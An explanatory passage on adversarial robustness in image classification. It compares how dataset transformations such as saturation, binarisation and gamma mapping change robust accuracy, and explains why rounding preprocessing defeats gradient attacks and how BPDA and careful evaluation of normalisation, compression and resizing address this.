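Smoothing and saturation are artificial transformations, so Ding and colleagues also tested gamma mapping, which resembles an everyday difference between photographs. It replaces each pixel value $x$ with $x^\gamma$ and is a common way to adjust exposure. Values of $\gamma$ below 1 brighten the picture, and values above 1 darken it. They made copies of CIFAR-10 with $\gamma$ between 0.6 and 1.4, then trained and attacked networks on them as before.

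Ordinary training gave almost the same clean accuracy at every γ, but with adversarial training, both clean and robust accuracy varied widely. The paper plots these results without listing the values.

Gamma mapping changes the distances between pixel values, as saturation does. At γ = 0.6, it multiplies small differences by about 1.5 around a dark value of 0.1 and by about 0.63 around a bright value of 0.9. At γ = 1.4, these factors are about 0.56 and 1.34. With ε fixed, the attacker gains where differences shrink and loses where they grow.

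Two laboratories could therefore photograph the same objects at different exposures, train with the same method, and report different robust accuracies. Ding and colleagues warn that robust accuracy on a benchmark may greatly overestimate or underestimate the robustness the same training method would achieve on a user's own images.

### A harder dataset that is easier to defend

Researchers often use Fashion-MNIST as a harder alternative to handwritten digits. Ding and colleagues compared it with a version they made by running every image through the Canny edge detector, a standard program for finding outlines. This leaves thin lines with only two pixel values.

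With ordinary training, clean accuracy was 92.7% on the original clothing pictures and 88.3% on the edges, since the outlines hold less information. With adversarial training, clean accuracy was instead higher on the edges, at 87.2% compared with 81.2% on the original pictures. Robust accuracy was 86.6% on the edges and 65.3% on the original pictures.

The edge pictures are thus 4.4 points harder to classify but 21.3 points easier to defend. Because they fail the clean-accuracy check in step 2, the comparison doesn't test representation alone, but it does show why a benchmark shouldn't be chosen by its ordinary difficulty, which is why the authors included it.

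The paper doesn't give the ε for this test, but it says the experiments were the same as on MNIST, which implies ε = 0.3. The 65.3% therefore can't be compared with a Fashion-MNIST result at, say, 8/255. The attacker also modifies the finished edge image. Someone who altered the photograph before edge detection could add or remove whole lines, and this test doesn't measure robustness to that.

### Does saturation leave the attacker less room?

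Ding and colleagues tested several explanations for the pattern. The simplest concerns the limits of the pixel range. An attacker can move a mid-grey pixel up or down by ε, but a black pixel only up and a white one only down, which halves the range of allowed changes. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the allowed region around a binarised image has a volume $2^{3072}$ times smaller than the largest possible one, compared with an average factor of only about $2^{84}$ for an original image.

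One experiment let the attack push pixels below 0 and above 1, which gives every variant the same volume of allowed perturbations. If saturated images were more robust because the attack had less room to change them, their robust accuracy should have fallen sharply. On binarised CIFAR-10 it fell only from 79.7% to 79.4%, and at saturation levels 4, 8 and 16 it didn't change. The largest drop was on binarised MNIST, from 98.1% to 96.1%, which was still higher than on any other MNIST variant.

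The volumes also fit the hypothesis poorly. At level 16 the allowed region is about $2^{387}$ times smaller than the maximum, so only around an eighth of the possible halvings have happened, yet robust accuracy has already stopped rising.

This test also exposes a weakness in the attack. At smoothing level 5, robust accuracy rose from 89.6% to 89.9% when the attacker gained more freedom. True robust accuracy cannot rise in this case, because the larger region contains the smaller one, so the less restricted attack must have missed some adversarial examples that the restricted attack found. The discrepancy is small, but it shows that these figures aren't exact worst cases.

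### Are the classes further apart?

Saturation also pushes images apart, and a wider gap between classes should leave more room for a robust decision boundary. To measure the gap, the researchers averaged each image's ℓ2 distance to the nearest 10% of images from other classes. They then averaged the smallest 10% of these values within each class, and averaged the results over the classes. The ℓ∞ distance would be useless here because almost any two images differ by nearly the full range at some pixel.

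This distance rose steadily with saturation, and robust accuracy tended to be higher when the distance was larger. The one exception among the MNIST variants was that the original digits were slightly closer together than those at smoothing level 2 but had higher robust accuracy (95.1% against 93.0%).

A more decisive test came from datasets with equal distances. Ding and colleagues shrank the contrast of the original and binarised digits towards mid-grey, with $\tilde{x} = \alpha(x-0.5)+0.5$, until the distance between classes matched that of a smoothed variant. At the distance of smoothing level 5, which is 6.85, the results were:

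| MNIST variant | Contrast factor α | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothed, level 5 | none | 89.6% |
| Original, reduced contrast | 0.932 | 94.9% |
| Binarised, reduced contrast | 0.790 | 98.5% |

So the average distance between classes cannot determine robust accuracy by itself. In the binarised images, with α = 0.790, black becomes 0.105 and white becomes 0.895. An attacker with ε = 0.3 can raise the dark value only to 0.405, so a threshold at 0.5 still recovers the clean image. Smoothing weakens this protection because it creates grey pixels, and the attacker can push any value between 0.2 and 0.8 across the threshold. An ℓ2 distance adds up differences over the whole image, so it does not show which pixels can be pushed across.

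Xiong and colleagues point out that researchers have no standard way to measure the separation between classes in a real dataset. This test therefore rules out only one measure of distance, and another might do better.

### Would a larger network help?

A narrower gap may also demand a more complicated boundary. Ding and colleagues illustrate this with two classes that lie on concentric spheres. A network with the usual ReLU units draws its boundary out of flat pieces. If the outer sphere is $r$ times as wide as the inner one, a symmetric boundary of flat faces that fits between them in $n$ dimensions needs at least

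$$e^{\,n/(2r^2)}$$

faces. For $n = 3072$ this is about 5 million when $r = 10$ and about $5 \times 10^{26}$ when $r = 5$. Adversarial training narrows the gap further, because it moves each training image towards the other class. A network that is large enough for ordinary training could then be too small for adversarial training.

The experiments partly support this. On the digits at smoothing level 8, a network with an eighth of the normal width reached a robust accuracy of 71.7%. The normal network reached 83.1%, one twice as wide reached 86.9%, and one four times as wide reached 83.8%. All four were well below the 94.5% that the smallest network reached on binarised digits.

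On CIFAR-10, the widest networks did much better under attack on their training images than on test images, and the gap was far larger than on MNIST:

| Network width | Original: training images | Original: test images | Level 16: training images | Level 16: test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 32.4% | 35.0% | 66.0% | 65.0% |
| 1 | 50.4% | 45.5% | 95.5% | 75.5% |
| 4 | 90.3% | 43.2% | 99.9% | 79.4% |

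The smallest network trained and tested on saturated images was more robust than the largest one trained and tested on the originals. That small network also did about as well on test images as on training images, so the benefit of saturation doesn't depend on the network memorising its training set.

On the original images, the widest network resisted the attack on 90.3% of its training images but only 43.2% of the test images, slightly worse than the middle network. It evidently had the capacity to separate most of the training images at ε = 8/255, but what it learned did not carry over to new images. At level 16, its accuracy under attack was also about 20 points lower on test images than on training images, but its clean accuracy fell by the same amount, from 99.9% to 79.9%, so the attack accounted for almost none of the loss.

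### Would more training images help?

That pattern suggests a shortage of data. Ding and colleagues trained on 1,000, 3,000, 9,000 and 27,000 images and on the full training sets, with a higher weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that discourages memorisation. On MNIST, robust accuracy on test images stopped improving at about 27,000 images and remained lower for the smoothed digits. On CIFAR-10, it was still rising at the full training set.

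More data might therefore raise the low CIFAR-10 figures, but a lack of data wouldn't by itself explain why two copies with the same number of images differ. Extra data also had different effects on binarised MNIST and binarised CIFAR-10, so the number of images needed depends on the classification task as well as the pixel values.

The amount of training data and the distance between classes may affect robustness jointly. Xiong and colleagues describe a result by Bhattacharjee and colleagues for linear classifiers. When ε is close to the distance between the classes, robustness requires extra training examples in proportion to the number of dimensions, but when ε is much smaller than that distance, it requires no extra examples. A transformation that moves the classes further apart could therefore reduce the amount of data needed. Ding and colleagues didn't test the two factors together,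 and they had no definitive explanation for their results.

### Why the CIFAR-10 curve levels off near 80%

The rounding argument from the previous section explains part of the pattern, the flat stretch from level 8 upwards. CIFAR-10 files store brightness in 256 steps, so no pixel is exactly mid-grey. The closest values are 127/255 and 128/255. Saturation at level 8 moves them to about 0.375 and 0.625, and at level 16 to about 0.25 and 0.75. An attacker limited to changes of 8/255 per pixel value can't push either one past 0.5, and all other values are further from 0.5.

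Rounding therefore turns any attacked image from these variants into the binarised original. Ordinary training on binarised CIFAR-10 produced a network with 80.3% clean accuracy. With a rounding step in front, that network has a robust accuracy of exactly 80.3% on every variant from level 8 up, and no attack is needed to measure it. The adversarially trained networks reached between 78.1% and 79.9% on those variants. They seem to have learned to rely on roughly the information that survives rounding, though nobody has examined their internals to check.

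This also accounts for the lost clean accuracy. At level 16, original pixel values of 0.7 and 0.9 become about 0.946 and 0.986, which are close enough that an attacker can make them identical by moving each by 0.02. An ordinary network can still use such small differences, which is how it reaches 92.9%, but a robust network has to ignore many of them. Clean accuracy under ordinary training therefore shows that the information is present in the images, but doesn't show that it will survive an attack.

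*On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) shows that, in general, the lowest possible robust error equals the Bayes error only if some Bayes classifier has a strict margin, meaning that images are practically never close enough to its decision boundary for the attacker to push them across. Binarised images meet this condition at the usual ℓ∞ perturbation limits.

The argument does not apply at level 4, where the two middle brightness values lie just within the attacker's reach. If a classifier rounded brightness values, the attacker could flip those pixels completely from black to white. The steep rise from 43.2% to 64.0% between levels 2 and 4 has no comparable explanation.

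### How much weight the results can bear

The variants from level 64 on fail the check in step 2. Ordinary clean accuracy is 89.6% at level 64 and 80.3% after binarisation, so the network's task is no longer the same. Level 16, which lowers ordinary clean accuracy by 2.1 points, is the strongest variant that supports a fair comparison. Most of the effect is still present at level 16, because robust accuracy hardly changes beyond it.

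The tables give one figure for each setting, with no measure of variation between training runs, so differences of about one percentage point are weak evidence of a real difference between settings. For example, the clean accuracy of 98.5% for ordinary training on binarised digits looks like an unlucky run, since networks half and twice as wide reached 99.2% and 99.4%.

The settings came from work on the original images, so any advantage they give would favor the originals. Poor tuning therefore can't explain why saturated CIFAR-10 did better, but it could explain part of the decline on smoothed MNIST, where doubling the network's width alone recovered 3.8 points at level 8.

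A 10-step attack on CIFAR-10 is weak by later standards. In Croce and Hein's tests, AutoAttack lowered the comparable model's accuracy by 3 points, but closing the gap between the original images and level 16 would take a drop of more than 30. A weak attack could explain that gap only if it failed much more often on the saturated images. This can happen when a network learns a step like rounding, whose gradient gives PGD no direction to follow. But the rounding classifier is guaranteed to reach 80.3% on those images, so the high figure is possible, whatever the true value for the trained networks.

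The certified network mentioned in the previous section provides firmer evidence for MNIST. Ding and colleagues trained it with Wong and Kolter's 2018 method, which computes an outer limit on how far any allowed perturbation can shift the network's outputs and trains the network to keep the right answer within that limit. At ε = 0.3, the certified robust error was 3.00% on binarised digits and 37.70% on the original digits.

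These two errors exaggerate the difference between the datasets, since the later MNIST model that Croce and Hein attacked had a certified robust accuracy of 93.32%, compared with 62.30% here. The binarised result is more useful on its own. It guarantees a robust accuracy of at least 97.00%, which is higher than the accuracy under attack of the adversarially trained networks on the original digits (95.1%) and on every smoothed variant. A stronger attack could lower the accuracy of those networks but not the guaranteed 97.00%.

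Ding and colleagues report that the certification method left an even higher error on the original CIFAR-10 photographs than on the original digits, but they give no figure. They report no certificate for the saturated copies, so the only evidence that robust accuracy rises from the original photographs to the mildly saturated ones comes from the 10-step attack.

### Attempts to repeat the experiment

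Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the full experiment using AutoAttack or a similarly strong attack. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) still cites the 2019 paper for the finding that robust accuracy is sensitive to the form of the data.

The closest partial repetition is by Pan and Zufelt (2020), in *On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning*. They trained new networks on copies of five datasets at half, normal and double contrast, and attacked them with ℓ∞ limits from 2/255 to 16/255. Clean accuracy stayed similar. On CIFAR-100, for example, it was 75.13% at half, 74.57% at normal and 72.15% at double contrast.

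Networks trained and tested on higher-contrast images were mostly more accurate under attack. On MNIST without any defence, the half-contrast network was 7 to 8 points less accurate than the others at ε = 2/255, and 33 points less accurate under FGSM at 16/255. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, however, double contrast sometimes gave lower accuracy than normal contrast at 16/255.

Pan and Zufelt suggest that higher contrast makes edges and other features easier to recognise, but a simpler explanation, the size of the attack relative to the contrast, would produce much the same result. Halving the contrast halves all differences between pixel values, so apart from the limits at 0 and 1, an attack with ε = 8/255 on the half-contrast copy is equivalent to one with ε = 16/255 on the original. They used no adversarial training, so their experiment supports the direction of the 2019 result but doesn't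 test its claim about robust training.

When the same researchers trained networks from scratch on resized CIFAR-10 images, clean accuracy never passed 65%, which is the problem step 2 is meant to catch. The networks had to start from parameters learned at the normal size. A difference in robustness between such copies of the dataset could come from the difficulty of training on them.

Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021), in *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, reversed the design by keeping the images the same and changing the task. They blended each CIFAR-10 photograph with an MNIST digit in equal parts, then trained some networks to name the digit and others to name the object. They trained 20 pairs of networks for each of three architectures, starting both networks in a pair from the same random parameters. To allow for different clean accuracies, they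 divided each network's average accuracy over ε from 0 to 0.3 by its accuracy without an attack.

Robustness still differed between the two tasks, so the form of the images can't fully explain the difference between MNIST and CIFAR-10. Recognising digits and recognising objects place different demands on a network even when the images match in form. However, Kunhardt and colleagues attacked only with single-step FGSM and didn't use adversarial training. Their experiment concerns how undefended networks fail, and the difference between the tasks might shrink or grow under the training that Ding and colleagues used.

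### A later explanation from the directions in the data

In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) studied which image changes a network is sensitive to. They measured the margin, here the smallest ℓ2 change that alters the prediction, separately for different spatial frequencies. Low frequencies describe broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies describe fine detail.

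Networks trained on MNIST and ImageNet had small margins at low frequencies and large ones at high frequencies. To test whether the architecture or the data caused this, the researchers swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and trained again. The small margins largely moved to the high frequencies, where the swap had put the useful information.

CIFAR-10 networks were sensitive to changes at all frequencies. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues removed the high frequencies from the training images, a network trained on the filtered images still classified 89.67% of the test images correctly, and its margins at the removed frequencies grew. The training images no longer varied in those directions, so training did not push the network to place a boundary along them.

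On this account, an altered copy can produce a network with different weak points because a network is vulnerable along the directions it uses to tell the classes apart, and a transformation changes those directions and how far apart the classes lie along them. This fits the failure of the volume hypothesis, since extra room in directions the network ignores doesn't help an attacker. But the margins are ℓ2 distances, which can't be converted into a robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, so the account doesn't predict how many percentage points a given amount of smoothing or saturation should add or remove.

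## Binarisation and other preprocessing inside the classifier

Before an image reaches a classifier's network, other software usually resizes, crops, rescales or compresses it. Some designers add a step such as rounding, hoping to erase adversarial changes. An attacker who tampers with the original image acts before all these steps, but in the experiments on dataset variants the attacker acted after the transformation. For binarised CIFAR-10 images, robust accuracy is about 80% with one order and below 40% with the other.

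### Attacking the whole pipeline

In *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018) write a classifier with built-in preprocessing as $F(T(x))$, where $T$ is the preprocessing step and $F$ is the network behind it. They measure ε on the original image $x$ and assume that the attacker knows both $T$ and $F$. An evaluator therefore has to look for a perturbation that works against $T$ and $F$ together. One built for $F$ alone may fail only because $T$ happens to disturb it, and an attacker who knows $T$ can build a better one.

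### Why rounding blocks a gradient attack

For pixel values between 0 and 1, rounding to $k$ evenly spaced levels is

$$T(x)_i = \frac{\lfloor (k-1)\,x_i + 0.5 \rfloor}{k-1}$$

With $k = 2$ this is binarisation, with a threshold at 0.5. By the chain rule, the gradient that PGD follows is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial T(x)_i}\cdot T'(x_i)$$

A tiny change to a pixel value of 0.48 leaves the rounded value at 0, so $T'(0.48) = 0$. The derivative is 0 everywhere except at a threshold, where it doesn't exist. PGD therefore leaves the image where it started, and the evaluator records the clean accuracy as robust accuracy, even if the system is easy to fool.

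Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that such problems were common. They examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference that year, all with claims of white-box robustness. Seven depended on gradients that were missing, random or numerically useless. Their attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially. One of the six was thermometer encoding, which rounds each pixel value to one of a fixed number of levels and passes the level to the network as a row of zeros and ones. Without added adversarial training, the attack reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at ε = 0.031.

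### Backward pass differentiable approximation

The attack that Athalye and colleagues devised for steps like rounding is called backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. A neural network computes its prediction in a forward pass and its gradients in a backward pass, and BPDA changes only the second:

1. Round the current image and compute the loss with the real $T$ and $F$.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the rounded image.
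3. Carry that gradient back to the unrounded image as if $T$ had been a smooth function $g$ that resembles it.
4. Take a step, and return to within ε of the original image if the step has left that region.

The simplest choice is $g(x) = x$, which ignores the rounding in the backward pass. Suppose a pixel has the value 0.48, ε is 8/255 and the step size is 2/255. The network receives 0, and the gradient at its input indicates that a higher value would raise the loss. BPDA moves the pixel to 0.488, 0.496 and 0.504. The first two steps leave the network's input unchanged, but the third changes it from 0 to 1. If the pixel starts at 0.30, the attack pushes it to 0.331, which still rounds to 0. This doesn't reduce how far the attack can move other pixels, because the ℓ∞ norm limits each pixel separately.

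Chen and colleagues use a smoother imitation of the rounding function, in which each level $c_t$ counts for more the closer the pixel value is to it:

$$g(x_i) = \frac{\sum_t c_t\, e^{-\alpha|x_i - c_t|}}{\sum_t e^{-\alpha|x_i - c_t|}}$$

For two levels this simplifies to an S-shaped curve, $1/(1+e^{-\alpha(2x_i-1)})$. With α = 10, the value they use for MNIST, its slope is 5 at the threshold and about 0.35 at a pixel value of 0.3. Because the slope is positive everywhere, an attack that uses only the sign of the gradient will move each pixel in the same direction with either choice of $g$. The curve would matter more for an ℓ2 attack, which has to divide a limited total change among the pixels and should concentrate it on those near the threshold.

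Readers judging a BPDA result should check that the attack kept the real preprocessing in the forward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the approximation in both passes, the attack was many times less effective against one defence and useless against another. BPDA also needs more steps than ordinary PGD because each step follows a slightly wrong gradient. Athalye and colleagues ran between 100 and 10,000 steps. *advertorch v0.1* (2019) describes a wrapper that makes it easy to keep the real forward pass and replace only the backward one.

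Two-level rounding also makes the attack easy to test. Once ε exceeds 0.5, an attacker can make the network receive any binary image, including a clean picture of another class, so accuracy should fall to about zero. If accuracy stays higher, the attack is failing.

Even a correct BPDA attack can overstate robust accuracy. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) compares BPDA with PGD on image-sampling steps that have a usable gradient. On both images tested, PGD with the true gradient was always better at finding an adversarial example.

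Some recent defences are tested with BPDA to save computing time. In diffusion-based purification, a generative model adds noise to an image and then removes it, ideally along with the attacker's changes. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) explains that exact gradients through the diffusion model take a lot of time and memory, so the usual BPDA attack ignores the purification when computing gradients. High accuracy under that attack may partly reflect the crude gradient.

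### One rounding step with opposite effects

Chen and colleagues put a rounding step in front of adversarially trained networks and attacked the combination with BPDA. They used ordinary PGD to attack the same networks without the rounding step. The table gives their results for two levels, in percent.

| Dataset | ε (0 to 1) | Clean, no rounding | Clean, rounded | Robust, no rounding | Robust, rounded |
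|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.40 | 98.18 | 92.72 | 97.32 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 86.26 | 82.68 | 71.53 | 66.52 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 87.25 | 74.59 | 45.50 | 34.30 |
| GTSRB | 8/255 | 94.11 | 68.43 | 74.34 | 55.55 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 96.40 | 56.20 | 5.20 | 11.90 |

Rounding raised robust accuracy by 4.6 points on MNIST and lowered it by 5.0 on Fashion-MNIST, 11.2 on CIFAR-10 and 18.8 on GTSRB. On ImageNet it gained 6.7 points at a cost of 40 points of clean accuracy. (The GTSRB figures aren't for the standard test set, because the researchers removed dark images that were hard to recognise.)

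Lower clean accuracy helps explain why robust accuracy fell with rounding on CIFAR-10. The attack lowered accuracy by 41.8 points without rounding and 40.3 points with it, so it did about as much damage in both cases. On MNIST, rounding reduced the drop from 5.7 points to 0.9 and hardly changed clean accuracy.

Comparisons between the ordinary and the adversarially trained networks in the same study need more care, because Chen and colleagues attacked the ordinary CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 2/255 and the adversarially trained ones at 8/255. The first attacker could flip only pixels with brightness values from 126 to 129, while the second could flip those from 120 to 135. After further training on binarised images, the ordinary network had a robust accuracy of 46.44% and the adversarially trained one 38.32%, but because the attacks differed, these figures do not show that adversarial training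 does harm.

Their ImageNet figures are easy to misread in the same way. Without rounding, the ordinary network reached 27.50% and the adversarially trained one reached 5.20%, but the ordinary network faced a single-step attack at ε = 1/255, while the adversarially trained one faced a ten-step attack at ε = 4/255. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and GTSRB, both kinds of network faced the same ε.

### Pixel clusters

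Chen and colleagues explain these results by how pixel values cluster. Rounding replaces each pixel's value with the representative value of its cluster, called the codeword. For this defence to work, the codewords must be far enough apart that a change of ε rarely moves a pixel from one cluster to another, and they must keep enough of the image for the network to classify it.

Nearly all MNIST pixels are close to black or white, so a few widely spaced codewords keep enough detail and leave few pixels near a boundary. CIFAR-10's training images contain about 4 million distinct colours, with no clear gaps between groups. For these images, a few widely spaced codewords lose too much detail, while many closely spaced ones leave a lot of pixels near a boundary.

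A rough calculation shows that an attacker can change the network's input substantially with few vulnerable pixels. If a CIFAR-10 image used all 256 brightness values equally often, an attacker with ε = 8/255 could flip one value in sixteen, or 192 of the 3,072. Rounding would block every change to the rest, but each flip would change a value in the network's input by 1 instead of 0.031, about 32 times as much. The largest change to the network's input would then have an ℓ2 length of $\sqrt{192} \approx 13.9$, compared with 1.74 without rounding.

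Rounding has a different effect on MNIST. Chen and colleagues estimate that an attacker can flip about 47 of the 784 pixels in a typical digit. Flipping all 47 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 6.9, less than the 8.4 that an attacker with ε = 0.3 could reach on unrounded pixels. ℓ2 length is only a rough guide to damage, but it fits the results. Rounding shrinks the attack on MNIST and concentrates it on the edges of the strokes, whereas on CIFAR-10 it protects most pixels and amplifies the changes to the others.

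The researchers also tried choosing the codewords from the data with k-medoids, a clustering method that picks the pixel values with the smallest total distance to all the others. On Fashion-MNIST, rounding to two levels chosen this way raised robust accuracy from 71.53% to 73.63%, whereas plain rounding lowered it to 66.52%. So whether two-level rounding helps can depend on where the threshold lies.

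On CIFAR-10 no choice of codewords helped much. Plain rounding to 32 levels gave 47.20%, and 300 colours chosen from the data gave 46.90%, against 45.50% without rounding. These gains are small enough that the difference between the attacks could explain them, because BPDA used approximate gradients on the rounded images while PGD used exact gradients on the originals.

A toy example shows why better codewords may not exist. Suppose each image is a single pixel, and the range from 0 to 1 is divided into $m$ narrow stripes that alternate between two classes. With far fewer than $m$ codewords, each one covers stripes of both classes, and the classifier makes many errors. With about $m$ codewords, the classifier can be accurate, but neighbouring codewords are so close that a small change moves a pixel from one to the next. Chen and colleagues think that ordinary networks divide up photographs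 in a similarly intricate way, and conclude that rounding is unlikely to make a fragile network robust except on the simplest datasets.

### A certificate for rounded images

Rounding does make one kind of proof easy. A pixel can change its codeword only if the attacker can bring it at least as close to another codeword as to its present one. Chen and colleagues list the codewords that a pixel $x_i$ can reach. If $c^*$ is the nearest, these are the codewords $c$ with

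$$|x_i - c| < |x_i - c^*| + 2\varepsilon$$

With codewords at 0 and 1, a dark pixel satisfies this for $c = 1$ when $1 - x_i < x_i + 2\varepsilon$, or $x_i > 0.5 - \varepsilon$. By symmetry, only pixels within $\varepsilon$ of the threshold can flip. If an image has $m$ of them, the network can receive at most $2^m$ different binary images. An evaluator can run the network on all of them and certify the image if every prediction is correct. The method uses no gradients, so gradient problems can't affect the result.

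This procedure certified 96.43% of 10,000 MNIST test images at ε = 0.1. The best earlier figure that Chen and colleagues cite is 94.18%, from a much more elaborate method.

The number of combinations to check doubles with every additional pixel near the threshold. At ε = 0.3, the researchers skipped any image with more than $2^{25}$ combinations, about 34 million, which excluded 95.67% of the test set. They certified 4.31% and found an error in the other 0.02%, so the certified figure is low almost entirely because of the skipped images.

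The same system was 97.24% accurate under Chen and colleagues' BPDA attack at ε = 0.3, so its true robust accuracy could be between 4.31% and 97.24%. The 97.24% figure may well be an overestimate, since they used only gradient attacks, which were usually not the most effective on MNIST in Croce and Hein's tests.

### Why binarised CIFAR-10 gives both 38.32% and 79.7%

Chen et al. and Ding et al. both trained networks adversarially on binarised CIFAR-10 images and set ε to 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. Their results differ by more than 41 points.

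| | Chen and colleagues | Ding and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked input | Original image | Binarised image |
| Robust accuracy without binarisation | 45.50% | 43.2% |
| Clean accuracy with binarisation | 78.35% | 80.0% |
| Robust accuracy with binarisation | 38.32% | 79.7% |
| Attack on the binarised system | 40 steps of BPDA | 10 steps of PGD |
| Training | Continued from a network adversarially trained on the originals | From scratch on binarised images |

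The two laboratories get similar baseline results on ordinary photographs, and their networks classify clean binarised pictures about equally well. However, binarisation lowers robust accuracy by 7 points in one study and raises it by 36 points in the other.

Nearly all of this is due to the attacked input, because the attacker can turn a pixel at the network's input from black to white only in the first study.

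The first system's score in the second test can be calculated exactly without running an attack. Its rounding step undoes any change of 8/255 to a binarised image, so its robust accuracy there would equal its clean accuracy, 78.35%. With the same trained network, rounding step, images and ε, robust accuracy is therefore at most 38.32% if the attacker acts before the rounding and exactly 78.35% if the attacker acts after it. All other differences between the studies together account for only the 1.35-point gap between 78.35% and Ding and colleagues' 79.7%.

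Ding and colleagues trained a WideResNet-28-4 for 80,000 steps, whereas Chen and colleagues used the networks and settings of Mądry and colleagues and retrained only briefly. Chen and colleagues report 10,000 epochs (passes through the data) but probably mean 10,000 steps, because they chose the length to save time. Their retraining may have been too short or badly tuned. It raised robust accuracy on binarised CIFAR-10 from 34.30% to 38.32% but lowered it on binarised MNIST from 97.32% to 92.89%.

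Nobody seems to have tested the opposite case, in which the network of Ding and colleagues receives its input from a rounding step and the attacker alters the original photograph. It would probably score far below 79.7%, because its training included changes of 0.031 to each input value but no flips from 0 to 1, the only changes this attacker can cause.

The first study's result, 38.32%, is the relevant one for defending a system that accepts ordinary photographs and binarises them, though that figure may still be too optimistic.

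### Normalisation and pixel scales

Normalisation subtracts a mean μ from each pixel value and divides the result by a standard deviation σ. It has an exact gradient and doesn't hinder an attack, but it turns a change of ε into one of ε/σ.

An evaluator who forgets this can report the wrong threat model. If σ = 0.25 and the attack program limits changes in normalised pixels to 8/255, the largest change in the photograph is $0.25 \times 8/255 = 2/255$. The evaluator has then tested an attacker with a quarter of the stated strength. Testing the intended attacker requires a limit of 32/255, about 0.125, in normalised pixels.

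The valid range of pixel values also changes, from [0, 1] to [−2, 2]. An attack program that still clips values to [0, 1] would damage the image before adding any perturbation.

If σ differs between the red, green and blue channels, a single limit on the normalised values lets the attacker change some colours more than others. If the software computes μ and σ separately for each image, the attacker can influence them too. The simplest remedy is to make normalisation the first layer of the tested model and measure ε on the pixels before normalisation, as Ding and colleagues did.

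Some software scales pixel values from −1 to 1. This range is twice as wide as the usual 0 to 1, so the same ε represents half as large a change. *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems* (Mukta, Sanjida and colleagues, 2026) uses this scale, with a smallest ε of 0.001. On a scale from 0 to 1 that is 0.0005, or about an eighth of one brightness step. Saving the attacked picture as an ordinary image file with 256 levels would erase such a change from any pixel that began at a whole brightness value.

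### Rounding to 8 bits, compression and resizing

An attack can produce pixel values that fall between the whole brightness levels an image file usually stores. If the attacker has to deliver a file, saving it rounds these values, so the evaluator should apply the same rounding before counting successes. At ε = 8/255, rounding often makes little difference. For example, PGD that starts from an 8-bit image and takes signed steps of 2/255 produces only whole brightness levels, so rounding changes nothing. With a random starting point or a very small ε, some successful perturbations may no longer fool the classifier after rounding.

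JPEG compression also rounds values, but it rounds the strengths of wave patterns in small blocks of the image, not the pixels. If the system compresses every image it receives, the evaluator should include compression in the forward pass and use BPDA for the gradient. If the benchmark's images were already JPEG files and the attacker changes the decoded pixels, the compression happened before the attack and gives no protection against it.

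With resizing, the norm matters as well as the order. Suppose software halves a picture's width and height by averaging each square of four pixels. To raise one pixel of the small picture by 0.03, an attacker can raise all four original pixels by 0.03. The ℓ∞ size of the change is the same in both pictures, so the same ε applies to both, except for pixels already close to black or white. The ℓ2 length of the change is 0.06 in the large picture and 0.03 in the small one. An ℓ2 limit of 0.5 at full size therefore allows a length of at most 0.25 at the network's input, and an evaluator who attacks the resized picture with a limit of 0.5 gives the attacker twice that limit.

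A fixed crop removes part of the image, but the attacker can still change the rest by as much as before. A crop chosen by other software is harder to evaluate because the attacker's changes can affect where the crop is placed.

### Face recognition with a different cropper

Face recognition systems depend on this kind of crop. A detector finds the face, and the software crops and resizes it before a network compares it with stored faces. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, Croft, Du and colleagues (2025) tested three attacks on 3,000 photographs of 300 people. The attacks are meant to protect privacy by altering a photograph so that it no longer matches other pictures of the same person.

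The researchers included face detection, cropping and resizing when they built the perturbations. They then tested the perturbations on systems that used the same recognition network but often a different face detector, out of seven in total. When the detectors matched, the attacks nearly always succeeded. In the worst mismatch, one attack's success rate fell from 100% to 22%. The choice of resizing method had little effect.

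That 22% came from an attack prepared for the wrong crop, so it doesn't establish a robust accuracy of 78%, which would require the system to recognise 78% of faces correctly under the worst allowed change. When Croft and colleagues built perturbations against several randomly chosen detectors and resizing methods at once, success against unfamiliar preprocessing rose by up to 27%. Their matched tests cover the whole pipeline, while the mismatched ones measure how well an attack carries over to a system the attacker doesn't fully know.

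### Filters that the attack ignored and filters that it included

Mukta and colleagues studied small networks for cameras and similar devices. They attacked three networks with a single step of FGSM, then processed the attacked pictures by blurring, JPEG compression, resizing or rounding pixel values more coarsely. The attacker knew the network but not the preprocessing, so the attack targeted only the network. At ε = 0.001, rounding to 4 bits recovered the correct label for 52.23% of attacked pictures with ResNet50, a standard network, 16.30% with the smaller MobileNetV2 and 0.20% with EfficientNetB0.

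Mukta and colleagues rightly treat these figures as upper limits, because an attacker who took the preprocessing into account would do better. The low figures are therefore more informative than the 52.23%, which doesn't show that rounding protects ResNet50.

Even the lowest figure needs checking, because the reported difference between clean and attacked images for EfficientNetB0 is the same at every ε and corresponds to a typical error of more than half the full brightness range. A perturbation of 0.001 could not cause a difference that large. The researchers attribute it to how the network scales its inputs, but a mismatch between the pixel scales of the attack and the network would produce the same pattern, as well as the reported 100% attack success and the almost complete failure of every filter.

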